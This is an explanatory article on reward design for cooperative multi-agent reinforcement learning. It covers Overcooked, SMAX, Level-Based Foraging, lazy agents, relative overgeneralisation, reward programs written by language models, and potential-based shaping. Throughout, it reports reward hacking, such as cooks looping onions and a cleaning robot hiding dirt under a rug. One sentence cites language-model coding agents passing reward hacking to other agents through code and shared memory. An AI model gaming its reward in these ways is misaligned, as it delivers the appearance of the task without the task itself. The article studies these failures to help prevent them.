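# Reward design for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: misaligned incentives and reward programs written by language models

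## What is a reward in cooperative multi-agent learning?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to carry out a task together. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a traffic signal or a game character. After each step the agents receive a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts their behaviour to increase the reward they collect over time. The reward is the algorithm's only description of the task, so the person who writes it determines what the team learns, sometimes unintentionally.

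The obvious choice is to reward the team only when it completes the task. This reward is faithful to the task but slow to learn from, so designers usually add smaller rewards for useful steps along the way. Since about 2023, researchers have also had language models write these added rewards as executable code, at first mostly for single agents and more recently for teams. Added rewards can greatly shorten training, but they can also teach a team to coordinate badly.

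### The formal setting

The state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In a cooking game, it includes where each cook stands, what each one carries and what is in every pot. A policy is an agent's rule for picking an action, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. All agents act at the same time, and their actions together form the joint action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

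Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, write the problem as a cooperative Markov game. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each of n agents, a transition rule giving the probability P(s′ | s, a) that joint action a turns state s into state s′, a reward function r_task(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The game is cooperative because r_task is a single number that every agent receives in full. The team looks for the joint policy, meaning one policy per agent, with the highest expected value of

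Σ_t γ^t · r_task(t).

Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, leaves out the discount and scores a team by the plain sum. That sum is the task return.

In practice, an agent often sees only part of the state. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models this case, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) uses it to define the cooperative problem. A Dec-POMDP adds a set of possible observations for each agent and the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action. Since a single observation may leave out relevant information, each agent chooses actions based on its whole history of observations and actions, but not on the other agents' histories.

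This makes the problem much larger. An agent with two actions and two possible observations can have 7 observation histories over three steps, so it has 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies, and a pair of such agents has 16,384 joint policies. With a fourth step, the pair has more than a billion. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best joint policy grows essentially doubly exponentially, whereas it grows polynomially for a single agent that sees everything. Amato notes that the problem is much simpler if every agent sees the full state, because one can solve for the joint policy as if for a single agent and then give each agent its part.

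### Why a sparse shared reward is hard to learn from

A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks earn 20 points only after they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, move the soup into a dish and serve it. That takes at least nine successful interactions with the dispensers, pot and serving area, plus the walking in between. Untrained agents act more or less at random and may go many episodes without serving a soup. Those episodes all score zero, whether the cooks got a full dish to within one step of the serving area or both stood facing a wall.

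When the team earns points, every agent receives them. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions, at which moments, produced those points. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes each agent's reward signal as partly spurious, because some of the reward comes from teammates' actions that the agent did not see. For example, a cook who wandered in circles while a partner delivered a soup receives the same 20 points as the partner, and becomes slightly more likely to wander next time.

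The opposite error also happens. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team that learns from goals. One player becomes the better shot. When the weaker one shoots, the result is worse on average, so the weaker one learns to stop shooting. They call such a player a lazy agent. In an experiment where one central learner chose both agents' moves, they also found that one agent did the work and the other did little.

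Another difficulty is that an agent's partners are learning too. Suppose each agent runs ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return to expect from each action, and treats its partners as part of the environment. Amato explains that the agent then learns the value of its own actions averaged over whatever its partners did during training. Once the partners change, the average is out of date, and the guarantee that Q-learning converges for a single agent no longer holds.

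Accurate estimates would also not be enough to ensure coordination. Two cooks who meet in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Left and right look equally good to each cook, so even if both follow their own estimates, they may choose mismatched sides and collide.

### The training reward and the score

The usual remedy is auxiliary reward, also known as shaping. During training, agent i receives at step t

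r̃_i(t) = r_task(t) + λ · r_aux,i(t),

where λ is a fixed weight, zero or larger. This is the form that Urgun and Gungor use. The task reward carries no index i, since it is the same for all agents. The auxiliary reward does carry one, so a designer can pay the cook who fills the pot and the cook who fetches the dish different amounts at different moments.

That index can change the type of game the agents learn in. Amato describes a Dec-POMDP as the special case of a partially observable stochastic game in which all agents have the same reward. If r_aux differs between agents, their training rewards differ too. They are then learning in the more general type of game, where one agent may gain at another's expense, even though the task itself is still fully cooperative.

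Urgun and Gungor's study and *GARDEN* both evaluate a trained team on task return alone, whatever auxiliary reward it learned from. The augmented return would be useless for comparing reward designs, since doubling every auxiliary reward raises it even if the team delivers no more soups. A team can also collect auxiliary reward while neglecting the task, and only a restricted class of shaping, called potential-based shaping, is guaranteed to prevent this.

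The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used combat benchmark, illustrates how far apart the two measures can be. It rewards both damage and victory. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the scenario with 27 marines against 30, a policy that acts at random collects about 10 of the 20 available points, because almost all the reward in that scenario is for damage and kills.

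### The learners

Cooperative algorithms differ in what information they use during training and execution. Under fully centralised control, each agent's action can depend on what all the agents observe. This requires constant communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Under fully decentralised learning, each agent learns alone. According to Amato, the most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's observations, but each trained policy takes only its own agent's observations as input. The reward is used only during training, so it can also draw on simulator data that no agent ever sees.

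Both Urgun studies train the agents with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which uses two neural networks. The actor turns an agent's observation into action probabilities. The critic estimates the expected return from the current situation, and it can take global information as input because it is used only in training. After the agents play a batch of steps, the algorithm computes an advantage for each action, which is roughly how much better things went than the critic had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. A clipping rule limits how much an update can gain by moving a probability far from its old value. Urgun and Gungor set the threshold at 20% in either direction.

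Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested MAPPO on four cooperative benchmarks and found it a strong baseline with little tuning. On most StarCraft maps, both MAPPO and a version whose critic saw only local observations did at least as well as the rival method QMIX from the same number of samples. Agents with the same observations and actions shared one set of network weights, which makes learning more efficient. This sharing matters for reward design because an auxiliary reward given to one cook changes the network that controls both.

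Value-decomposition networks (VDN) and their successor QMIX address credit assignment in the learning algorithm, by splitting the value of a team's joint action among the agents. Sunehag and colleagues' VDN treats that value as the sum of one learned value per agent, each computed from that agent's own history. *QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a mixing network that uses the full state and can combine the agents' values in more complex ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.

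### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Overcooked test bed, based on the video game of that name, because existing environments did not make coordination hard enough. Two cooks move on a small grid. Each has six actions: four moves, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front. Every soup served gives both cooks 20 points, and the pair tries to serve as many as it can in a fixed time, 400 steps in the original and 200 in Urgun and Gungor's experiments. The problem is fully observed, which makes it easier, because both cooks see the whole kitchen, and the difficulty comes from the floor plans.

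In Cramped Room, the cooks share a tight space and mainly have to keep out of each other's way. In Coordination Ring, they must travel between the bottom-left and top-right corners of a loop, and they get stuck if they have not settled on a direction. Carroll and colleagues observed that agents trained only with other agents came to expect either clockwise or anticlockwise traffic, and repeatedly collided with people who went the other way.

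In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver, so the pair does best by dividing the work that way. In Forced Coordination, the cooks stand in separate sections of the kitchen, so they cannot collide, but they must pass items across to serve any soup. In Counter Circuit, a path runs around a central counter, and the good but non-obvious strategy is to pass onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it.

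*JaxMARL* is a software library that runs both the game and the training on a graphics processor. Rutherford and colleagues report that one training run with a PPO-based method takes about a minute in Overcooked and ten minutes in their combat game. This speed matters for reward searches that train a new team for every candidate reward.

The library's version of Overcooked includes native shaping, a hand-written auxiliary reward that goes to whichever cook performs a step. A cook gets 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when the kitchen needs one, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. A three-onion soup therefore earns 17 points of shaping in total, and each cook also gets 20 points when it is delivered. If one cook does everything, that cook trains on 37 points and the partner on 20. If one fills the pot and the other picks up the dish and the soup, they train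 on 29 and 28. The shaping gives no points for leaving an onion on a counter within the partner's reach, although no soup can be made in Forced Coordination without such handovers.

Designers normally fade this shaping out. Carroll and colleagues reduced theirs linearly to zero over training, and the reference configuration in *JaxMARL* also decays it. Urgun kept it constant in *GARDEN* to match the schedule of the generated rewards, so the "native shaping" baseline there is not quite the *JaxMARL* default.

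### SMAX and Level-Based Foraging

SMAX is Rutherford and colleagues' simplified remake of the StarCraft challenge. Each allied unit is an agent. It sees the health, position and type of other units only within its sight range, and it can move in four directions, stop, or shoot at a chosen enemy. A built-in heuristic controls the enemy units. Some scenarios fix the forces, such as five marines against six, or ten against eleven. Others draw unit types and starting positions at random in every episode. This randomness addresses a known weakness of the original benchmark, where a policy given only the time step and its own ID number could win a fair share of fights on many maps.

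In SMAX, half of the total return comes from reducing enemy health and half from winning. Urgun separates the two. The task reward is 1 if the team eliminates all enemies and at least one ally survives, so the average task return is the win rate, and the reward for damage counts as native shaping. Rutherford and colleagues argue that any win rate below 50% is a failure to learn, since a team could always copy the enemy's heuristic and break even. That seems right when the forces are equal, but it can hardly hold when ten marines fight eleven.

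Level-Based Foraging is a simpler game in which agents collect food on a grid. Every agent and food item has a level, and agents next to an item can load it only if the combined level of those trying is at least the item's level. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) defines seven Level-Based Foraging tasks, which vary in grid size, number of agents, how much the agents see, and whether all agents must work together to load each item. Some later tasks, such as those in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), subtract 0.1 points for a failed attempt to load.

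Who gets the reward varies between studies, and this is easy to overlook. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) an agent that helps to load an item receives

(food level × agent level) / (sum of all food levels × sum of the loading agents' levels),

which makes the returns of all agents add up to 1 when they clear the grid. If agents of levels 1 and 2 together load the only item, of level 3, they receive 1/3 and 2/3. The stronger agent earns twice as much for the same joint act, so the reward is individual even though the work is joint. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a cooperative reward, scaled by the total value of the food, and sets the food levels so that no agent can load anything alone. Each agent there sees only the 3 × 3 patch of grid around it.

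## How can an added reward make a team coordinate worse?

Training tends to find behaviours that earn many points without serving the task, if any exist. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The cause can be a flawed scoring rule or a loophole in the simulated world. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly because they lost no points for leaving the play area. A team can fail in these ways, as a single agent can, but it can also fail because of how points are divided among its members.

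### Subgoals that an agent can repeat

Suppose a reward program gives a cook 3 points for each onion it picks up, because soup needs onions. The cook can collect these points without making soup by putting an onion down on a counter and picking it up again. Doing this ten times earns 30 points, more than the 20 for a delivered soup.

Each round of lifting and dropping an onion takes two steps, so the cook earns 1.5 points per step. The best Cramped Room team in Urgun and Gungor's experiments scored 188 points in 200 steps, or 0.94 per step. Even if one cook on that team had picked up every onion and received the bonus for each, it would have earned only about 1.36 points per step. So with this bonus at full weight, a cook earns more by lifting and dropping an onion than by cooking on that team.

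A smaller weight λ helps only partly. At λ = 0.1 the loop earns 0.15 points per step, far less than a working team earns. But an untrained team earns nothing, so early in training the loop may still be the best behaviour either cook has found. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies training on several rewards at once but not teams, explains why an early lead matters. The algorithm learns from what the agent currently does, so an action that brings reward sooner becomes more frequent, makes up more of the training data and becomes more frequent still. In one test, the true objective weighted a hard criterion at 90% and an easy one at 10%, but training weighted them equally. The true reward rose at first, then fell as the easy behaviour took over.

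Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) reported a well-known case from robot soccer in which the designers added a reward for getting the ball. According to Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024), the robot learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tried to score. Parr also describes a simulated cyclist that gets a bonus for staying upright, and may learn to ride in circles if turning towards its destination risks a fall.

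*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) found a similar effect in simulated soccer. A striker that received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from far out ended up standing on the ball, and it averaged 1.7 goals. Another learner had to reach a minimum average reward, which the small bonuses could not supply, so it kept searching and averaged 74 goals. Whether a reward helps or harms can therefore depend on the algorithm that learns from it.

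*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which rewarding a means to a goal backfires badly. An agent leaves a common state, passes through the means and reaches a goal worth M points. It then returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time. The real task gives a penalty of 1 point for each step at the means. Suppose the designer replaces this penalty with a reward of M/20 per step. A full lap then earns M + M/20, which is more than the agent would earn by staying at the means only if the lap takes fewer than 21 steps. If laps are longer, the best policy under the new reward is to stay at the means forever, and no policy is worse for the real task.

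They argue that the danger is greatest when an agent can rarely reach the goal but can easily return to the intermediate step. Overcooked meets both conditions, since a soup takes 20 steps to cook and onions are always available. The theorem covers only the three-state example with a single agent, so it does not establish how often real reward programs have this problem. Overcooked's built-in reward shaping avoids the simplest loops because it rewards putting an onion in a pot but not picking one up.

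A subgoal can also have a shortcut that no such condition catches. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot on a sensor that counted the cells without visible dirt. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it. The trained robot scored 23 of a possible 24 on the sensor, covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin. The experiment used a single floor plan, built to contain the loophole.

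In a team, one agent's exploit usually spreads to its teammates. If the cooks share one network and one of them discovers the onion loop, the next update makes the loop more likely for both. Exploits can also spread without shared weights. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that language-model agents passed on reward hacking, through code and shared memory, to agents that had not learned it.

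### Competition for individually paid work

Even a subgoal that can't be repeated can make coordination worse if the program rewards only the first agent to reach it. Suppose a program gives 3 points to the cook who puts an onion in the pot, and nothing for fetching a dish. The pot needs one more onion and both cooks are holding one, so they race to the pot. The cook who gets there second earns nothing and has to put its onion down before it can fetch a dish, and the soup stays in the pot until somebody brings one. The team would have done better if one cook had gone for the dish from the start.

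The same reward gives a cook a reason to hoard onions. The cook can collect them on the counter next to it, stand in the only free square beside the pot and add them one by one. It earns 3 points for each onion, but its partner cannot reach the pot with a dish. A similar but less obvious conflict arises in corridors. A cook that steps aside for its partner loses two steps it could have used to earn rewards, and it benefits from the time its partner saves only through a slightly earlier soup.

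Urgun and Gungor write that badly specified shaping leads to hoarding and the pursuit of particular subtasks, which show up in Overcooked as congested corridors and timing failures. But they did not count these behaviours separately, so their experiments do not show how often an individual bonus was the cause. Cooks can also block a corridor because they have not learned to pass each other.

*Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022), a review, describes a general trade-off in which agents with their own shaped rewards learn faster but also learn selfish behaviour that keeps the team from its best result. In one of its examples, traffic control, each signal earns reward for keeping its own queue short. A signal can do that by releasing cars into a street that is already full, which moves the queue to the next junction.

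An alternative is to reward the whole team. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) argues for this with an example in which visiting one location, the switch, makes it possible to collect a reward at another. An agent that receives only its own reward gets nothing for visiting the switch, but an agent on a team gets a share when a teammate collects the reward. The paper proves only that environments exist in which a larger team makes the visit more likely to earn something, but many cooperative tasks have this structure, such as when an agent leaves an onion on a counter for a partner.

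*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) placed three learners in an environment with an agent that acted at random and two others with fixed behaviour. Average results got worse when every agent received the group's average reward instead of its own, because each learner's reward then also depended on what the other five agents did. After the experimenters removed the random agent, averaging gave slightly better results than individual rewards, although the learners needed many iterations. The learners had also struggled with the size of the state space under individual rewards, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing rewards. Still, it suggests that the value of a team reward depends on how much noise the teammates add to it.

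### Payment concentrated on one role

In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes on its side of the counter, and the other has the pots and the serving area. For each soup, the first cook must pass three onions and a dish across. The second cook gets 14 of the 17 native shaping points per soup. The first cook can earn only the 3 points for the dish and gets nothing for its four or more handovers.

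Even the cook with the larger shaping reward cannot learn quickly, because it cannot earn its 14 points until its partner happens to leave an onion on the counter. The partner has little reason to do so before the pair has delivered some soups and started to receive the shared 20 points. The shaping therefore gives the least guidance for placing the onion on the counter, which the rest of the task depends on.

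Urgun and Gungor describe this as an asymmetry in learning, in which one agent receives strong updates and the other receives weak or noisy guidance. In their search on this layout, the later reward programs spread the auxiliary reward more evenly, and the teams delivered more soups. The programs also changed in other respects, so the two trends are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. Equal totals would not be enough to ensure coordination, because a program could give the dispenser-side cook 14 points for picking up onions even if the cook never passed them on.

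### Lazy agents

Sharing every point equally removes the rivalry, but it gives agents more reason to be idle. Sunehag and colleagues' lazy agent, the weak football player who learns to stop shooting, was rewarded only for the outcome. A shared auxiliary reward can make this problem worse.

An added reward can strengthen a learning signal that already points the wrong way. Suppose a beginner cook keeps getting in a skilled cook's way, so that in an average episode the beginner's activity adds one soup but reduces the skilled cook's output by one and a half. If both cooks receive 20 points for each soup, being active changes the beginner's return by 20 × (1 − 1.5) = −10, and the beginner learns to stand still. If both also receive the 17 points of native shaping per soup, each soup is worth 37 points to each cook, and being active lowers the beginner's return by 18.5 points. Since a cook that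 stands still gets no practice, the beginner may never become skilled enough to increase the team's total output.

Rewarding the beginner for its own steps would keep it active but risks the racing and hoarding that individual bonuses encourage. There is no general rule for the right balance, because it depends on how much the agents get in each other's way.

Task return is also a poor way to detect a lazy agent, since a team with one busy agent can score as much as a team with two half-busy ones. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) cites measurements in Overcooked by Biswas and colleagues, in which teams with similar returns differed greatly in how much the cooks helped each other. This was on a layout where the cooks could manage without each other's help.

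Individual agents can improve from a team reward alone, although *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) claims that such a reward provides no gradient for individual improvement. *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that the PPO agents that kept pace with QMIX in StarCraft shared their weights and learned only from the team reward, and that hide-and-seek agents trained in the same way developed a division of labour. Shared weights probably help because an idle agent picks up the skills its partner practises whenever their observations are similar. They should help less when the roles differ as much as they do in Forced Coordination.

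### Relative overgeneralisation

An agent learns the value of each action as an average over what its partners did. If most partners so far have been clumsy, a joint action that is excellent with a competent partner can look worse than a mediocre action that needs no partner. This is called relative overgeneralisation. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as agents settling on a worse equilibrium because they adapt too cautiously to noisy partners. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

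A small game shows how a bonus can worsen coordination. Each of two agents either hands over an item or collects alone. The task reward is 20 points for each agent if both hand over, and zero otherwise. The designer adds a bonus of b points for any agent that collects alone. The table lists the first agent's training reward, then the second's.

| | Second agent hands over | Second agent collects |
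|---|---|---|
| First agent hands over | 20, 20 | 0, b |
| First agent collects | b, 0 | b, b |

Let the first agent hand over with probability p and the second with probability q. The first agent's expected training reward is

20pq + b(1 − p).

Raising p changes this at the rate 20q − b. So handing over is the better choice only if q is greater than b/20.

Suppose b = 12 and each agent starts with a one-half probability of handing over. Handing over is worth 20 × 0.5 = 10 points on average, and collecting is worth 12. The rate is −2, so each agent hands over less often, which makes handing over worth less to the other. By the time both probabilities have dropped to 0.4, the rate has doubled to −4. Eventually both agents always collect, and each earns 12 points in training while the task return is zero.

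Both agents would have earned 20 by handing over together, so the bonus has not changed which outcome is best, even by the inflated training score. In the onion example, by contrast, the loop is the best policy under the reward as written. A more thorough optimiser would only make the onion loop worse, but it could help the pair in the handover game if it found the joint move.

When the bonus b is between 0 and 20, both handing over and both collecting are equilibria. With b = 12, an agent whose partner always hands over would reduce its reward from 20 to 12 by collecting, and an agent whose partner always collects would reduce its reward from 12 to 0 by handing over. If both agents start with the same probability of handing over, they learn to hand over when that probability is above b/20 and to collect when it is below. Without the bonus, the rate is 20q, which is positive whenever the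 partner has any chance of handing over, so the pair would have learned to hand over, though perhaps slowly.

One half is also an optimistic starting point, because a real handover takes several correct moves by each side and untrained agents rarely make them all. If the partner completes its part in one episode out of a hundred, any bonus above 0.2 points pushes the pair towards collecting.

Giving the bonus to both agents does not remove the trap. An agent that collects still adds b to its own total, whatever its partner does, so the threshold stays at b/20. Splitting the bonus so that each agent gets b/2 halves the threshold, which falls to 0.3 for b = 12, and a pair that starts at one half then learns to hand over. Rewarding the handover instead of the collecting removes the trap altogether in this game, provided the agents cannot repeat the handover just to earn more bonuses.

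A penalty for failed handovers has the same effect as a bonus for the safe act. Suppose collecting earns no points, and an agent that hands over without a willing partner loses c points. The expected value of handing over is 20q − c(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above c/(20 + c). A penalty of 30 gives a threshold of 0.6, the same as the bonus of 12. A designer who adds such a penalty to discourage sloppy handovers may therefore discourage all handovers. Some algorithms counter this by giving bad outcomes less weight in their updates, so that early failures do not discourage agents from trying a joint act again.

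The threshold also explains why the same reward can be harmless at one point in training and harmful at another. A bonus of 12 does no harm if the partner already hands over nine times in ten, but it destroys the pair's coordination if the partner hands over only half the time. *The End of Reward Engineering* warns that a reward that produces cooperation at iteration 1,000 may induce defection at iteration 2,000, as the agents' policies shift. The paper does not measure this effect, but in the handover game it could happen after any disturbance that pushes q below the threshold.

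Molinghen and colleagues measured a similarly structured failure on a larger scale. In their grid world, a laser beam kills any agent that enters it, except one of the beam's own colour, which can block the beam for others. The reward was +1 for each agent that reached an exit, another +1 when all were out, and −1 for each death. Blocking a beam for a teammate earned nothing by itself. Two agents trained on 500 small layouts and then played 500 new ones. On layouts where escape required no help, MAPPO got both agents out in 78.8% of episodes. On layouts where one agent had to help the other, it got exactly one agent out in 86.7% of episodes and both in 0.2%. Across the algorithms they tested, when only one agent escaped, the other was still alive at the end in 90.4% of cases, having never crossed the beam.

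The incentives are consistent with this outcome. The agent that can leave by itself earns a point by doing so, but it then stays at its exit and can no longer block the beam. The other agent gains at most 2 points by crossing if its partner is blocking the beam and loses 1 point if not. Crossing is therefore worth trying only if the partner blocks the beam more than a third of the time, which is unlikely for an untrained partner.

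The experiment compared layouts under only one reward, so it cannot show that the points for single exits caused the failure. Rewarding only joint escape would remove the incentive to leave early, but that reward would be so sparse that the agents might learn nothing. The researchers chose each algorithm's settings by the share of agents that got out, because joint escapes were too rare to guide the choice. This may have favoured settings that are good at getting one agent out.

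### A draft reward for five marines against six

Urgun's *GARDEN* study shows how much revising a reward can change a team's results. A language model wrote a reward program for SMAX and tested drafts in the battle of five marines against six. The team trained on an early draft won 22 of 256 evaluation episodes (8.6%). The language model then examined records of the fighting and of missed chances to shoot. It removed the penalties that individual marines received for failing to survive, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised the terms for attacking, evading and the end of the battle. A new team, trained from scratch on the revised draft, won 238 of 256 episodes (93.0%).

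Relative overgeneralisation is a plausible explanation. A marine that stays out of range avoids its own penalty, whatever the others do. A marine that attacks helps the team only if enough others attack too, and against a larger force it is likely to die if they do not. When its partners hesitate, holding back looks best to each marine, and the team loses. The missed chances to shoot fit this account, but marines may also miss them because they aim at the wrong enemy or have moved out of position.

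The language model changed several terms at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of the survival penalties. The new attack terms alone might explain the difference. Urgun also trained only one team on each draft, with the same random seed. Still, luck in training is unlikely to explain a gap of 84 percentage points. In the study's ten-against-eleven battle, where Urgun trained ten teams on each reward, the win rates of teams with the same reward typically differed from their average by about 3 points. Both rewards were development drafts, and neither was the program that the study selected. Training several teams on the first draft with only the survival penalties removed would show how much those penalties mattered, but Urgun does not report such a run.

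## Which added rewards leave the task unchanged?

The cook gains from the onion loop because it keeps its 3 points after it puts the onion down. A designer could remove that gain by taking the points back at that moment. Potential-based shaping generalizes this fix, and a proof shows that the reward it adds does not change which policies are best.

### The cancelling sum

The designer writes a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. States that seem closer to success, such as a kitchen with two onions in the pot, get higher numbers. When an agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the auxiliary reward

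F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the learner itself uses. Over an episode that passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_N, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + … + [γ^N Φ(s_N) − γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1))].

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to

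γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

In the onion loop, let Φ be 3 while the cook holds an onion and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The cook receives 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97 points for picking the onion up and 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3 points for putting it down. The loss comes one step later, so the discounted sum is 2.97 − 0.99 × 3 = 0. If the cook holds the onion longer, each extra step gives −0.03 points and the discounted sum is still zero. A program that left out γ would give 3 points for picking the onion up and −3 for putting it down, so the cook would gain 3 − 2.97 = 0.03 discounted points per loop.

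Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form never changes a single agent's optimal policies, whatever the potential. They also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in some task.

A small example shows why the converse holds. Suppose an agent can go from one state to another directly or through a third state, and the auxiliary reward gives it 4 points more for the detour. If the task gives 2 points for the direct route and nothing for the detour, the detour earns 2 points more in training even though the direct route is better in the task. This can't happen with a potential-based reward, because it gives both routes the same discounted total.

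An auxiliary reward that is not potential-based can still be harmless. Overcooked's native shaping is one that is not potential-based. After a soup is served, the kitchen is roughly back where it started, so a potential-based reward would have added up to about zero, ignoring discounting, whereas the native shaping gives 17 points. It is still a standard training aid in that game, although the designer has no proof that it is safe.

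### Several agents

In a team, an agent's best policy depends on what its partners do, so the corresponding result is about equilibria. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. The proof fixes the policies of all agents but one. For the remaining agent, shaping lowers the return of every policy by Φ(s_0), so its best response does not change. The same argument applies to every agent.

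The potentials can also differ between agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved this independently, along with the converse for games, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. One cook's potential could count the onions in the pot while the other's depends on whether that cook holds a dish, and the equilibria would still be those of the original task. This is useful in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have different jobs. With potential-based shaping in the handover game, an agent that collects alone would have to return its bonus b by the end of the episode, which would remove the b/20 threshold that the bonus created.

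### Which equilibrium the team learns

Most cooperative tasks have several equilibria, and some are much worse than others. Added rewards that satisfy the theorem preserve both the good and the bad equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one a team will learn.

Devlin and Kudenko used a small game to show how much this matters. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents get 10 points if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by playing safe.

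Pairs of Q-learning agents trained for 100,000 episodes in each of 100 runs. Without shaping, the agents learned to match about 72% of the time. Shaping with a potential that was highest in the matching state raised this to 100%, while a potential that was highest in the mismatching state reduced it to zero, and the agents learned to play safe.

Even the bad potential did not make the agents settle on mismatching. Devlin and Kudenko also tested a reward that was not potential-based, which gave 30 points for entering the mismatching state and never subtracted them. A mismatch was then worth a net 20 points before the other bonuses, and the agents learned to mismatch. Potential-based shaping therefore prevented the worst outcome, although a poor potential still kept the team from reaching the best one.

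The reason is that shaping changes what agents try early in training. For basic Q-learning with a fixed potential, Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping has the same effect on behaviour as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial value estimates. A single Q-learner that keeps exploring eventually corrects bad initial estimates. But in a team, partners adapt to an agent's early behaviour, so the agent's estimates may eventually become accurate for a poor equilibrium. A good potential can therefore help a team avoid relative overgeneralisation, but potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee that it will.

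### Where the potential comes from

The theorem holds for useless potentials too. A constant potential has no effect on which actions look better, and one that rises as the cooks move away from the stove slows their learning. Lu and colleagues show that the ideal potential is the value of each state under equilibrium play. An agent could then compare actions by their immediate rewards, without planning ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the game, so in practice Φ has to approximate them.

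Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, say that how to choose a useful potential is an open question, and they investigate deriving one from a symbolic plan. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, instead start from existing intrinsic rewards, such as bonuses for exploring, and convert them into a potential-based form. In two small grid tasks, the converted rewards kept a single agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up its training.

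A designer or a language model may even revise the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantees still hold as long as the program uses the potential a state had when the agent entered it. Suppose a cook picks up an onion when holding one has a potential of 3, and the designer then lowers that potential to 1. The cook must still lose 3 points when it drops the onion. If it lost only 1, it would gain 2 points for picking up the onion and dropping it.

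### The last step of an episode

The cancelling sum leaves the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which depends on where the episode ends and therefore on what the agents did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this term can change the best policy. In one example, an agent can end the episode in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in a state with no reward and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, ending in the state with no reward gives the agent a higher total once the shaping term is added.

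The same thing can happen in Overcooked, where episodes stop after a fixed number of steps. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 25 while a cook holds a finished soup. If a cook at the serving area serves its soup on the last step, it gets 20 points and loses the potential of 25, for a total of −5. If it stands still, the potential does not change and it gets 0, so it learns to keep the soup.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. Standing still then gives −25 points and serving gives −5, so serving is better by 20 points, as in the task. The same kitchen state can keep its normal potential in the middle of an episode, so a reward program needs an input that identifies the last step. A program whose only inputs are the positions of cooks and items cannot apply the rule.

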